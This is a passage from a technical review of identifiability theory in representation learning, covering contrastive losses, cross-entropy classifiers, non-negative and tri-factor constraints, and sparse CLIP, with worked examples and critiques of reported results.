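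p(z̃|z) = exp(κ z·z̃)/C.

A larger κ puts z̃ closer to z, and all directions away from z are equally likely. If the encoder is flexible enough to match this distribution and minimises the loss with infinitely many negatives, then h = f∘g is a constant times a rotation, perhaps with a reflection.

The proof begins with the sum over negatives. As M grows, this sum approaches M times an average over all images. Apart from constants, the loss then equals the cross-entropy between the true distribution of z̃ and the distribution implied by the encoder,

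q(z̃|z) = exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ)/C_h(z).

Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Zimmermann and colleagues let the outputs have length √(τκ), which a learned rescaling can provide. Taking logarithms of p = q gives

κ z·z̃ − log C = h(z)·h(z̃)/τ − log C_h(z).

For z̃ = z, both inner-product terms equal κ, so the constants must be equal. Therefore h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃ for every pair. Since inner products determine distances, h preserves all distances up to one common scale. To show that h is also linear, let e₁, …, e_N be the unit vectors along the factor axes. Their images h(e₁), …, h(e_N) are perpendicular and equally long, and the inner product of h(z) with each h(eᵢ) is τκzᵢ. Hence h(z) = z₁h(e₁) + … + z_N h(e_N), which is linear in z.

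The InfoNCE loss depends only on inner products, which a rotation doesn't change, so size and stripes may still share units. Later variants such as non-negative and tri-factor contrastive learning try to remove this rotational ambiguity. Zimmermann and colleagues also remove it by changing the assumed pairs. They let the factors fill a box or another convex body and replace the inner product with a negative distance. If the true pairs and the loss both use the sum of absolute differences, as in a Laplace distribution, only the factors' order, sign and scale remain ambiguous. The same holds for other Lᵖ distances with p ≥ 1, except the Euclidean distance (p = 2).

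On KITTI Masks, a set of pedestrian outlines from driving videos, the Laplace loss reached an MCC of 77.1% for frames 0.05 seconds apart, compared with 58.3% for a Gaussian loss and 66.1% for SlowVAE. At 0.15 seconds, the Laplace loss and SlowVAE were about equal, at 79.4% and 79.6%, and the Gaussian loss reached 60.2%.

### The 3DIdent test

To test the theory on more complex images with known factors, Zimmermann and colleagues rendered 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 images of a coloured object above a coloured ground under a spotlight. Ten factors control each image: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, two for the colours of the object and ground, and two for the spotlight's position and colour. The factors are sampled uniformly from a box. A positive pair is two images whose factors are close, so the experimenters control how each factor changes. The encoder was a ResNet-18.

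| Positive pairs | Form assumed by the loss | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | box, Gaussian | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Laplace | box, Gaussian | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian | unbounded space, Gaussian | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Gaussian | sphere, von Mises–Fisher | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Image augmentations | sphere, von Mises–Fisher | 45.5% | 46.3% |

The first row meets the assumptions for linear recovery and comes close to an encoder trained directly on the true factors, which reached an R² of 98.7% and an MCC of 99.3%. With Gaussian pairs, the theorem guarantees linear recovery but not a high MCC. Zimmermann and colleagues think the box explains the high MCC, because a rotated box no longer lines up with the original. Without the box, R² hardly changes but the MCC falls to 54.9%, so the units contain the same information with the factors mixed together.

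The last two rows, which use the standard InfoNCE loss, show much worse results. The fourth row still has controlled pairs, but its encoder must map factors from a box onto a sphere. Replacing the controlled pairs with ordinary augmentations (crops, colour changes and similar edits of one image) lowers R² by another 20 points. The test therefore supports the theorem when the experimenters know how the pairs arise, but gives much less support to the method people use on photographs.

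### Real augmentations

The von Mises–Fisher assumption implies that a second view changes all factors to the same extent. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that augmentations do nothing of the kind. A strong crop may keep only a small part of the photograph, blurring changes sharpness moderately, and neither is supposed to change the object's class. They therefore assume pairs of the form

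p(z⁺|z) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ)²),

where a large λᵢ means that factor i hardly changes. Their loss, AnInfoNCE, learns the weights λᵢ along with the encoder. At its minimum, rotations can mix only factors with equal weights. If all the weights differ, order and sign are the only ambiguities left, so unequal change can actually help to identify single factors.

AnInfoNCE worked well with controlled pairs. On images of digits generated from ten known factors, with λ ranging from 5 to 50, it reached an R² of 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE. In tests with only two levels of λ, InfoNCE lost the more variable factors completely.

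The underlying factors of photographs are unknown, so Rusak and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could detect augmentations, such as changes in brightness or contrast, from the representation, where chance is 50%. On ImageNet, AnInfoNCE raised average detection accuracy from 74.4% to 79.3%, but object classification accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, detection accuracy rose from 57.7% to 80.5% and classification accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.4%.

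These scores come from the layer people normally use, but the theorem covers the output of the projector, a few extra layers that follow it during training. The loss applies to the projector's output, where the detection scores on ImageNet were only 53.0% for InfoNCE and 57.1% for AnInfoNCE. The representation that should contain all the factors had lost nearly all of this information.

A further experiment with digits points to the augmentations as the main cause. With the same encoder and training procedure, AnInfoNCE reached an R² of 1 when the second views came from the known generator, but 0.44 when they came from augmentations. Augmented pairs didn't follow the assumed bell curve in factor space, and their distribution sometimes had two peaks. Rusak and colleagues know of no theory that covers this case.

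On Causal 3DIdent, a related set of rendered images with seven object classes, single augmentations caused fewer problems. With colour changes alone, AnInfoNCE beat InfoNCE on R² (0.56 against 0.22) and accuracy (98% against 90%). But real photographs need several augmentations at once. On CIFAR10, training with colour changes alone cut accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6%. Results on Causal 3DIdent were also mixed when the views came from the generator. AnInfoNCE reached an R² of 0.94 with a non-linear readout but only 0.38 with a linear one, so the representation contained most of the information, but not in the linear form that the theorem predicts under its assumptions.

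Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that augmentations give identifiability only if they vary every degree of freedom in the data, a requirement they call unrealistic. For instance, cropping and recolouring a photograph of a chair never show the chair from behind. The theorems also assume unlimited data and training that reaches the exact minimum of the loss. In practice, the loss often flattens out near the minimum, where models with nearly equal losses can have quite different representations.

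Encoders trained without negatives, such as DINOv2, mostly lacked such guarantees in 2025. Reizinger and colleagues name one exception, DIET, which trains a network to recognise each training image as its own class. They note that contrastive and non-contrastive encoders often have similar representations, and suggest that some non-contrastive encoders may be identifiable too. Testing this on photographs would require a large data set with known factors. The closest they found was ImageNet-X, which has only yes-or-no labels for its factors.

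## What does training on image labels recover?

DIET treats every training image as its own class, so it differs from ordinary classification only in its labels. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that DIET can recover latent factors up to a linear map, and that training on ordinary class labels such as "blue jay" can too. Both results apply to the layer just before the classifier, which people normally use as the representation, rather than to the output of a projector.

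### Classes as clusters

The theorem assumes that the factor vector z lies on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and the factors of its images follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around that centre:

p(z|c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z).

The result assumes that all classes are equally common, that different factors always give different images, and that the differences between the class centres span all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 classes. If a continuous encoder f and a linear classifier together reach the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss, then h = f∘g, the map from the factors to the encoder's output, is linear.

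The spanning condition requires every factor to help tell some classes apart. If every class had the same average horizontal position, all the centres would have the same coordinate on that axis, and the theorem would not apply.

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data, with an invertible neural network as the generator. For 5 factors and 100 classes with κ = 10, a linear readout recovered the factors with an R² of 99.8%. R² fell to 97.2% for 10 factors and 82.1% for 20. Packing each class more tightly around its centre (κ = 50) reduced R² to 65.5%, even though the data still met the theorem's assumptions. They suggest that when the classes are this tight, coarse features already bring the loss close to its minimum, so the gradients become small and noisy and training stalls.

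The result also survived label noise, with R² falling only slightly when 80% of the labels were replaced with random ones. This robustness is an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't explain, because the noise preserves the order of the classes but the log-odds are no longer linear in the factors. For example, if an image's true probabilities for two classes are 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1. After the relabelling, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42, and the odds are about 1.4 to 1. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the robustness to the symmetry of the noise, but they are not quite right that this should leave the optimal classifier scores unchanged.

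### Rendered objects and photographs

Reizinger and colleagues ran a test on images from DisLib, a collection of data sets, most of them rendered, with known factors. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict only the object's category and then fitted linear readouts for the continuous factors. They left out periodic factors such as orientation because a network may represent a full turn as a curve rather than a line. The table gives the correlation between true and predicted values for some of the factors.

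| Data set | Factor | From pixels | From the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D | object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D, real images | vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Cars 3D | elevation | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| smallNORB | elevation | 0.15 | 0.79 |

These are large improvements over the pixels, but they probably do not support the theorem. In dSprites, every shape appears at every position, so the category carries no information about position and the spanning condition fails. Predicting the labels did not require the network to encode position, yet a linear readout recovers it. An untrained network might have done nearly as well, but the only baseline is pixels.

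For the test on photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, which gives human yes-or-no judgments on whether a photograph is unusual in some respect, such as being darker than usual. They trained linear classifiers on the representations of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet categories, to predict 16 of these labels and which half of the ImageNet category list a photograph belongs to. Accuracy was significantly above the chance level of 50% in most cases, but some labels, including "darker" and "brighter", were also predictable from pixels or untrained networks. These results are weak evidence for linear recovery, since the theorem predicts nearly perfect accuracy. Reizinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are probably not the true factors.

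### Why the optimum is linear

Zhou and Klindt start from a more general assumption, which is that the log-odds between any two classes are linear in the factors. With a weight vector w*_y for each class y, the true label probabilities are

p(y|z) = exp(w*_y·z) / Σ_c exp(w*_c·z).

The vectors w*_y form the rows of a matrix W*. Adding the same vector to every row doesn't change any probability, so Zhou and Klindt subtract the average row. The rank of the resulting matrix is the effective dimension, n' = rank(W*). This is the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the labels, and with C classes it is at most C − 1.

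This label model can arise in two ways. In the first, the label comes before the factors, as when someone thinks of a digit and then draws it. Zhou and Klindt assume that the factors are then non-negative and independent within each class, and that each follows an exponential distribution, whose density is highest at zero and falls off at a rate λ. Let z₁ be size and z₂ the strength of the stripes, and let classes A, B and C have the rates (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1). Class A then has large objects with faint stripes, because the mean is 1/λ. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

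log [p(A|z)/p(B|z)] = z₁ − 2z₂ and log [p(B|z)/p(C|z)] = 2z₁ − z₂.

These two combinations are independent, so n' = 2. The log-odds have no constant term because the rates multiply to 4 in every class. Zhou and Klindt call this condition constant conditional entropy, since it makes the factors equally uncertain in every class. They also assume enough variation between classes for n' to equal the number of factors, n.

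In the second way, the factors come first, and a person names what is in the photograph. The factors can have any distribution, and the labels may depend on fewer than n combinations of the n factors. Zhou and Klindt write W* = U*A*, where A* reduces the n factors to n' measurements and U* turns these into class scores.

In both cases the network computes m units h(z) and predicts the labels from a linear readout U, with one row u_y per class. Its cross-entropy loss is the uncertainty of the labels themselves, which no network can reduce, plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. If m is at least n', a linear h can make this divergence zero, so every global minimum predicts the true probabilities exactly. Dividing the probabilities of two classes and taking logarithms removes the sums in the denominators,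 which leaves

(u_a − u_b)·h(z) = (w*_a − w*_b)·z.

For the example with two units, let M have rows u_A − u_B and u_B − u_C, and let N have rows (1, −2) and (2, −1). Then M h(z) = N z. N is invertible, so M must be too, and h(z) = M⁻¹N z. The encoder f is still non-linear, since it has to undo g, but the map h from factors to units is linear. The loss does not determine M, so h may be any invertible linear map, including the 45-degree rotation that mixed size and stripes.

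### What the labels leave free

A network with more than n' units has directions that the classifier ignores. In this case the theorem gives

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with Uν(z) = 0,

where A has rank n' (and U is centred in the same way as W*). The term ν(z) has no effect on any prediction, so it can be zero, non-linear or arbitrary without changing the loss.

ImageNet's 1,000 categories allow an n' of at most 999, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so at least 1,049 of its dimensions are free. These are directions rather than particular units. A single unit will therefore usually contain both free and constrained parts, and it may respond non-linearly to a factor even at a perfect minimum. Projecting the representation onto the span of the readout's rows removes the free part.

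The free part may also explain the dSprites result. Since the category doesn't depend on position, Az can't contain position, and the readout must have recovered it from ν(z). The architecture or the course of training may well preserve such information, but the labels don't guarantee it. The theorem also covers only the last layer. Nelson and colleagues start from a similar result for that layer to develop a theory of the earlier layers.

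### Too few units

If m is smaller than n', a linear encoder must map some combination of factors to zero. Images that differ only in that combination get the same predicted probabilities, although their true probabilities differ. A non-linear encoder can't remove this error completely, but it can map each image to the representation that gives the smallest error.

Suppose a single unit serves all three classes in the example, with readout weights 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C. For a given image, the best value of the unit makes the predicted p(A) − p(C) equal to the true one. For an image with size 1 and no stripes, the true difference is 0.67, so the best value is 1.25. At size 2, the difference is 0.88 and the best value is 2.18, whereas a unit linear in size would have given 2.50.

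Zhou and Klindt prove that this happens generically, meaning outside special cases such as two classes with identical weights. Suppose a linear encoder were optimal, and consider the images it sends to zero. For these images, the network predicts a uniform distribution over the classes. At an optimum, no small change to the encoder's output for any one of them could lower the loss. Since the true probabilities vary among these images, this is possible only if the readout weights are the same for every class. But then the network would predict a uniform distribution for all images, and some other linear encoder would do better, which contradicts the assumption.

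Their experiment used 8 factors and 64 classes, with n' = 8. It compared a linear encoder with a small neural network at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units. Below 8 units, the network had a lower KL divergence than the linear encoder for all three factor distributions (exponential, Gaussian and uniform on a sphere). At 8 and 10 units, both had a divergence close to zero. The encoders received the factors themselves rather than images, so the experiment tests the threshold at n' but not the inversion of g.

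The threshold could matter for vision transformers. ViT-B/16 has 768 units in its last layer, so if ImageNet's categories depend on more than 768 combinations of factors, the model's optimal representation is non-linear. Nobody knows the number of combinations, n', for ImageNet.

### Non-negative units with low energy

Recovering single factors requires further constraints. For the case where the labels cause the factors, Zhou and Klindt add two, both at exact capacity (m = n = n'). The first is that no unit can be negative, as after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The second is that, among all minima of the cross-entropy loss, training reaches the one with the lowest energy, the average of ‖h(z)‖². They fix the total variance within classes because otherwise the network could lower the energy by shrinking its units and enlarging the readout weights to compensate.

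At exact capacity there is no free part, so h(z) = Az with A invertible. The units must be non-negative both for an object with size but no stripes and for one with stripes but no size, so all the entries of A are non-negative. Mixing non-negative factors with non-negative weights raises the mean for the same variance, and so raises the energy. For example, in a class where size and stripes both have rate 1, and therefore mean 1 and variance 1, a unit equal to z₁ has an energy of 1 + 1² = 2. The mixture (z₁ + z₂)/√2 also has variance 1, but its mean is √2, so its energy is 3. The lowest-energy solution therefore gives each factor its own unit.

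This argument requires non-negativity. The second unit of the 45-degree rotation, (z₂ − z₁)/√2, has mean 0 and energy 1, so the rotated pair has total energy 3 + 1 = 4. The two separate factors have the same total, so energy alone can't be used to distinguish them from the rotated pair.

Zhou and Klindt tested this with 5 factors and 100 classes, this time using a non-linear generator. Linear recovery was almost perfect in every condition, but individual outputs matched single factors only when the factors were non-negative and exponentially distributed and the outputs used ReLU. Even then, training was slow. Without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, 3 of 10 runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million updates. With a weight decay of 0.03, all 10 did, half of them within about 133,500 updates.

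Exact capacity is hard to achieve. ResNet-50 can't achieve it on ImageNet, because n' is at most 999 and the layer has 2,048 units. ViT-B/16 would need an n' of exactly 768, and even then its outputs can be negative.

### Sparse factors behind the labels

The second route applies when the factors cause the labels. There may then be many more factors than measurements, in which case a linear readout can't recover them all from Az. Zhou and Klindt assume that at most k factors are active in any image and that the spark of A* exceeds 2k, so different k-sparse factor vectors always give different measurements.

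The learned matrix A also has this property. If Az = 0, the network's log-odds are all zero, so the true log-odds are zero too, which requires A*z = 0. The converse also holds because both matrices have rank n', so A = BA* for some one-to-one linear map B. A and A* therefore have the same linearly dependent sets of columns and the same spark, so each k-sparse factor vector still has its own representation, and sparse decoding can recover that vector.

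Zhou and Klindt also show that if L1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse vector exactly with A*, it does so with A. But B can make decoding harder when there is noise. For example, if B stretches the plane containing the three atoms at 120 degrees tenfold along the horizontal axis, the coherence rises from 0.5 to 0.985, though the spark remains 3 because no two atoms are parallel. A small error can then lead to the wrong code, and guarantees based on coherence, such as the one for orthogonal matching pursuit, do not carry over from A* to A.

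In the experiment there were 16 factors, 8 measurements, 8 units and 64 classes, with 1, 2 or 3 factors active at a time. As the KL divergence approached zero, A came to discard the same combinations as A*, as predicted. Zhou and Klindt then tried to recover the factors from the units in three ways:

- An L1 method that knew A recovered them almost perfectly at every k.
- An ordinary linear readout levelled off at an R² of about 0.5, because 8 units carry only half of 16 dimensions.
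- Unsupervised dictionary learning, which had to find the atoms as well, reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active factor and clearly less with two or three.

Someone with a trained vision model doesn't know A, and only dictionary learning matches that situation. With one active factor, every representation lies on one of 16 lines, and by Hillar and Sommer's theorem two samples per line are enough to make the dictionary unique. Zhou and Klindt had thousands of samples, so the gap between 0.86 and 1 is more likely due to the learning procedure than to a lack of information in the representation. They use the theorem to explain why sparse autoencoders work, but it shows only that a unique sparse code exists for a known A, and an autoencoder also has to learn the dictionary.

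### How much the assumptions matter

Zhou and Klindt violated the assumptions behind the non-negative route one at a time. Their reference runs used ReLU outputs and a weight decay of 0.03, and each number is an average over ten runs.

| Change | MCC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Conditional entropy differs between classes | 0.662 |
| The same, with a bias term for each class in the readout | 0.962 |
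| Factors correlated within classes (0.5) | 0.968 |
| Log-normal instead of exponential factors | 0.668 |
| Signs of the factors flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Signs flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |
| Linear outputs instead of ReLU | 0.968 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |

Whether conditional entropy is constant matters little in practice. If the product of the rates differs between classes, the log-odds gain a constant that a readout without a bias term can't represent, but most image classifiers have a bias term for each class. Unequal class frequencies also only add a constant to the log-odds.

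The sign of the factors is a bigger problem, though the score of 0.049 probably exaggerates it. When signs are random, the labels depend only on a factor's magnitude, so the network can learn only the magnitude from them. Magnitude is uncorrelated with the signed value, so a unit that tracked one factor's magnitude perfectly would still score about zero. The network does still lose the sign, which would affect any factor that can be positive or negative, such as horizontal position relative to the center.

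The result for linear outputs is surprising because the proof relies on non-negative units to rule out rotations. Weight decay penalises the weights in every layer rather than the energy of the output, so it may favour single factors for a reason the theorem doesn't cover.

Global optimality is a more serious assumption than any in the table. As with contrastive learning, the theorems describe exact minima, which training only approaches. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that models whose cross-entropy loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum can have entirely dissimilar representations. Confident predictions illustrate how this can happen. If the true log-odds between two classes are 10 and a network predicts 20, its representation may be off by a factor of two in that direction, but its expected loss on the image is only 0.0004 too high.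 A low training loss is therefore not enough evidence of linear recovery. The same paper proves that models must have similar representations, up to certain linear maps, when their predictions are close under a different distance.

Image labels make it harder to recover the factors. In their experiments on capacity and sparse recovery, Zhou and Klindt trained on the true probability of every class, whereas ImageNet gives one category per photograph. If people agree completely on what a photograph shows, the true log-odds are infinite, and the log-linear model doesn't hold for any finite factors.

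Finally, the sparse route assumes that a few active factors produced each image. Zhou and Klindt consider this the largest gap between their theory and real data, and suggest that whether such a process exists may be a philosophical question. They instead test a consequence of the theory by matching units between trained vision models, between language models, and between the brains of two macaques.

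## Which training constraints align single units with concepts?

In a classifier, non-negative units with low energy can recover single factors. Contrastive encoders need an additional constraint because rotating the representation leaves their usual loss unchanged. Giving each unit its own importance weight or forbidding negative values can remove this freedom to rotate.

### Why rotation leaves the loss unchanged

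Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I. The InfoNCE loss uses only inner products, and replacing f with Rf gives

(Rf(x))·(Rf(x′)) = f(x)ᵀRᵀRf(x′) = f(x)·f(x′),

so every similarity stays the same, and so does the loss. This is why the InfoNCE recovery theorem stops at a rotation. The loss therefore gives no unit a preferred meaning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, point out that the same is true of any unconstrained loss that uses only pairwise similarities or distances. CLIP has this symmetry too, provided that the same rotation applies to images and captions.

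The theory of both remedies uses a simpler relative of InfoNCE, the spectral contrastive loss, which Jeff HaoChen and colleagues introduced in 2021:

L = −2·E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²].

The first average is over positive pairs and the second over unrelated pairs. Suppose there are finitely many views. Let P(x) be the probability of drawing view x, and P(x,x′) the probability of drawing x and x′ as a positive pair. Define a matrix Ā with entries P(x,x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)), and a matrix F whose row for view x is √P(x)·f(x). Expanding the square then gives

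‖Ā − FFᵀ‖² = L + constant.

Minimising the loss therefore means factorising Ā. The rotation problem reappears here, because FR and F have the same product: (FR)(FR)ᵀ = FFᵀ.

### Tri-factor contrastive learning

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery*, replace the inner product with a weighted one,

f(x)ᵀS f(x′) = Σⱼ sⱼ fⱼ(x) fⱼ(x′),

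where S is a diagonal matrix of learned, non-negative weights called the importance matrix. They also add a decorrelation term, ‖E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ] − I‖², which is zero when each unit has an average square of 1 and the product of any two units averages zero. Both parts are necessary. Without the second, the network could multiply unit j by √sⱼ, which would turn the weighted product back into an ordinary one that any rotation preserves.

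Two units with weights 0.9 and 0.5 show how this works. Their similarity is 0.9·z₁z₁′ + 0.5·z₂z₂′. If we rotate the units by 45 degrees and keep the weights, it becomes

0.7·z₁z₁′ + 0.7·z₂z₂′ − 0.2·(z₁z₂′ + z₂z₁′).

No other choice of weights repairs this, because after a 45-degree rotation the first two coefficients are always equal.

At the optimum, the weights are the k largest singular values of Ā, where k is the number of units. Each unit is the matching singular vector divided by √P(x). If these singular values are all different, each singular vector is determined up to a scale factor. The decorrelation term fixes its length, so only the sign is free, and sorting the weights fixes the order of the units. Zhang and colleagues then fix the sign with a reference image for each unit.

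If two singular values are equal, the two corresponding units can rotate freely within a plane. If both values are 0.7, for example, the similarity in that plane is 0.7 times an ordinary inner product, which rotation does not change. Units with other singular values are still identifiable. In practice, nearly equal singular values are also a problem because a small error can rotate the solution substantially. With singular values of 0.51 and 0.50, an error of 0.005 in the off-diagonal entry that links the two directions rotates the solution by 22.5 degrees. The same error rotates it by less than one degree when the values are 0.9 and 0.5.

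Zhang and colleagues tested uniqueness on a random 5,000 × 3,000 matrix. Ten solutions of the ordinary factorisation were 101.8 apart on average, while ten solutions with the importance matrix were identical. They computed these solutions with standard matrix algorithms, so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show that separately trained networks agree.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the constraint raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 73.5% to 74.1% for SimCLR and lowered it from 72.3% to 71.2% for the spectral loss. Images with the highest values in the ten most important units looked more alike than those for the ten least important.

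### Non-negative contrastive learning

Wang and colleagues keep the loss but pass the final outputs through a ReLU. F then has no negative entries, and the problem becomes non-negative matrix factorisation. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung popularised this technique in 1999 by using it to split photographs of faces into parts.

To see how the two constraints differ, suppose there are two equally common clusters, dogs and cats, and three equally likely views: a dog's face, a cat's face, and a patch of fur that could come from either. A positive pair is two independent draws from the same cluster. The rows of Ā are then (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1), each divided by 3, and its singular values are 1, 2/3 and 0.

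| View | Non-negative units | The same units rotated by 45° | Tri-factor units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1.22) |
| Cat's face | (0, 1.41) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1.22) |
| Fur | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The first two solutions have the same inner products (for example, 0 between the two faces and 1 between a face and the fur), so the ordinary loss is the same for both. But the rotation gives the cat's face a value of −1, which a ReLU can't output. Any other angle also makes some entry negative, unless it only swaps the two units.

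The tri-factor solution is the forbidden rotation with its units reordered and one rescaled. It is unique up to sign because the singular values 1 and 2/3 differ. But its most important unit has the same value for every view, and its second contrasts dogs with cats. A constant unit arises in general, because the vector with entries √P(x) is always a singular vector of Ā for its largest singular value, 1. If we removed the fur, both singular values would be 1, and the tri-factor units would no longer be identifiable, even though the clusters would be perfectly separate.

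Non-negativity works differently because it prevents cancellation. The rotated faces have an inner product of zero only because −1 and +1 cancel. Without negative values, two views can have an inner product of zero only if no unit is active for both. The loss pushes apart images that rarely form positive pairs, so these images tend to activate different units, and each unit comes to respond to a cluster of similar images.

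The uniqueness theorem makes this precise under three conditions:

- Positive pairs are independent draws from the same latent class, which may be finer than a label (a breed of dog, say).
- Every latent class has at least one image that belongs to it alone.
- There are as many units as latent classes.

The only optimal solution, up to order, is then

φ_c(x) = P(c|x)/√P(c),

so each unit gives the probability of one class on its own scale. To prove this, Wang and colleagues start from the fact that any other solution must be φ multiplied by an orthogonal matrix T. An image that belongs only to class c has one non-zero entry, so multiplying by T gives a positive multiple of row c of T. That row can't contain negative numbers. The same is true of every row, and perpendicular rows without negative entries can't overlap, so T only reorders the units.

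The second condition is the hardest to satisfy. If the clearest dog image were 80% dog and 20% cat, and the clearest cat image the reverse, rotations of up to 14 degrees would keep all values non-negative. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of images activated fewer than 20 units, but even the sparsest activated two. Wang and colleagues take this as approximate support for the condition and attribute the extra active units to noisy training.

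Another possible explanation is that there are more units than classes. Two units can then share one class, for example as 0.6φ_c and 0.8φ_c, without changing any inner product, so the solution is not unique. Each unit still responds to a single class.

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues drew each positive pair from a single CIFAR-10 class, so there were ten latent classes. The non-negative network concentrated its activity in about ten units, as the theory predicts, while the ordinary network spread its activity much more evenly.

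### Consistency and entropy scores

To measure whether units match classes, Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, call a unit active on an image if its absolute value exceeds 10⁻⁵. Let p_{j,c} be the share of the images activating unit j that belong to class c. Semantic consistency and semantic entropy are then

SC_j = max over c of p_{j,c} and SE_j = −Σ_c p_{j,c} log p_{j,c}.

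If 60% of a unit's images show dogs, 30% cats and 10% horses, its consistency is 0.60 and its entropy is 0.90. Higher consistency and lower entropy mean the unit matches one class more closely. The reported scores are averages over all units that are ever active. Cui and colleagues also report entropies weighted by activation strength.

Their own method adds a gate to each non-negative unit. They argue that common backgrounds place conflicting demands on training. For example, a unit for blue sky should be high for two views of the same bird, but low when the loss compares the bird with an aeroplane in the same sky. A small extra network therefore computes a probability for each unit and image, and sets the unit to zero if the probability is 0.5 or less. A penalty keeps these probabilities close to a chosen value ρ.

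| Data set | Method | Consistency (%) | Entropy | Linear accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 10.00 | 2.30 | 87.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-negative | 53.82 | 1.38 | 87.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gated | 56.50 | 1.25 | 88.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 1.00 | 4.61 | 59.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Non-negative | 9.91 | 3.77 | 60.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gated | 22.02 | 3.09 | 60.69 |
| ImageNet-100 | Standard | 1.00 | 4.61 | 68.31 |
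| ImageNet-100 | Non-negative | 14.93 | 3.26 | 69.63 |
| ImageNet-100 | Gated | 36.14 | 2.37 | 70.44 |

The claimed gain of 142.1% on ImageNet-100 is a rise from 14.93% to 36.14% with 2,048 units. Even after this rise, nearly two thirds of the images that activate an average unit lie outside its main class. With 4,096 units, the score rises from 17.58% to 24.92%, a gain of 42%. On CIFAR-10 the gain is only 5%.

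The consistency scores for standard contrastive learning mean very little. Its units are almost never exactly zero, so each counts as active on every image and gets a score of one divided by the number of classes. Even a unit with high values for dogs and tiny nonzero values for everything else would get this score.

It is also unclear why the gates help. Cui and colleagues set ρ to 0.6 on ImageNet-100 and 0.8 on the CIFAR sets. The penalty is lowest when a gate's probability equals ρ, so these values favour open gates, although the paper describes the penalty as a preference for sparsity that switches off common features. Values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.4 do favour closed gates, but on CIFAR-100 they gave a consistency of 5.7% to 7.1%, lower than with no gates.

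The proposed explanation that gradients conflict has somewhat better support. Larger batches, which average out noise in the gradients, raised the consistency of the ungated method on CIFAR-100 from 9.91% to 19.99%, though its linear accuracy fell to 55.03%.

### Parts, textures and shared attributes

A more basic problem with class-based scores is that many useful concepts aren't classes. A unit that is active only on stripes, and equally often in five kinds of animal, has a consistency of 0.20 and an entropy of 1.61. A polysemantic unit that responds equally often to donuts and carrots scores better on both measures, with 0.50 and 0.69.

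Cui and colleagues' illustrations of high-entropy units in the non-negative model show one for grass, one for human faces and bodies, and one for blue backgrounds. Units that their gates often switched off responded to foliage, to water and mud, and to grids such as cages, window blinds and keyboards. Cui and colleagues treat all six as nuisance features, but a person could name each one, so some of the gain in consistency may come from suppressing nameable units.

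The gated model's representation as a whole keeps information about the background in Waterbirds, a data set of birds against land or water. A linear classifier identified the background with 93.38% accuracy, compared with 93.33% without gates. But a linear classifier can combine many units, so we can't tell from this result whether any single unit still represents water.

Rarely active units also get inflated scores. A unit active on a single image has perfect consistency, and one active on ten random images from 100 equally common classes would average about 14%, close to the non-negative model's 14.93%. Wang and colleagues observe that many of their units are active on only a few images, so chance may account for some of that model's score.

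Measures that don't use classes show smaller or less uniform gains. Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each unit adds about an image beyond what the other units contain. On ImageNet-100, the average over the best 100 units rose from 0.0069 to 0.0387 with non-negativity, but the average over all units hardly changed (0.0047 and 0.0048).

On dSprites, whose factors are known, Wang and colleagues used the mutual information gap, which is high when one unit is much more informative about a factor than any other unit. The gap rose from 0.037 to 0.065, out of a maximum of 1. They suggest that the augmentations were poorly suited to these simple images. However, the theory doesn't guarantee a much larger gap, because it ties units to clusters of images, and a continuous factor such as position need not form clusters. It also doesn't guarantee that units will correspond to parts of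 objects, as they did for faces in Lee and Seung's work, because the matrix being factorised records which views occur together rather than their pixels.

### Sparse CLIP

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied non-negativity to a much larger model, adding a ReLU after CLIP's final layer and making that layer 72 times wider, from 768 to 55,296 units. The ReLU alone lowered accuracy in small trials, and extra width helped only when combined with the ReLU. Penalising the sum of absolute values, or keeping only the 512 largest values, gave sparse codes from the start of training but lower accuracy than the ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually.

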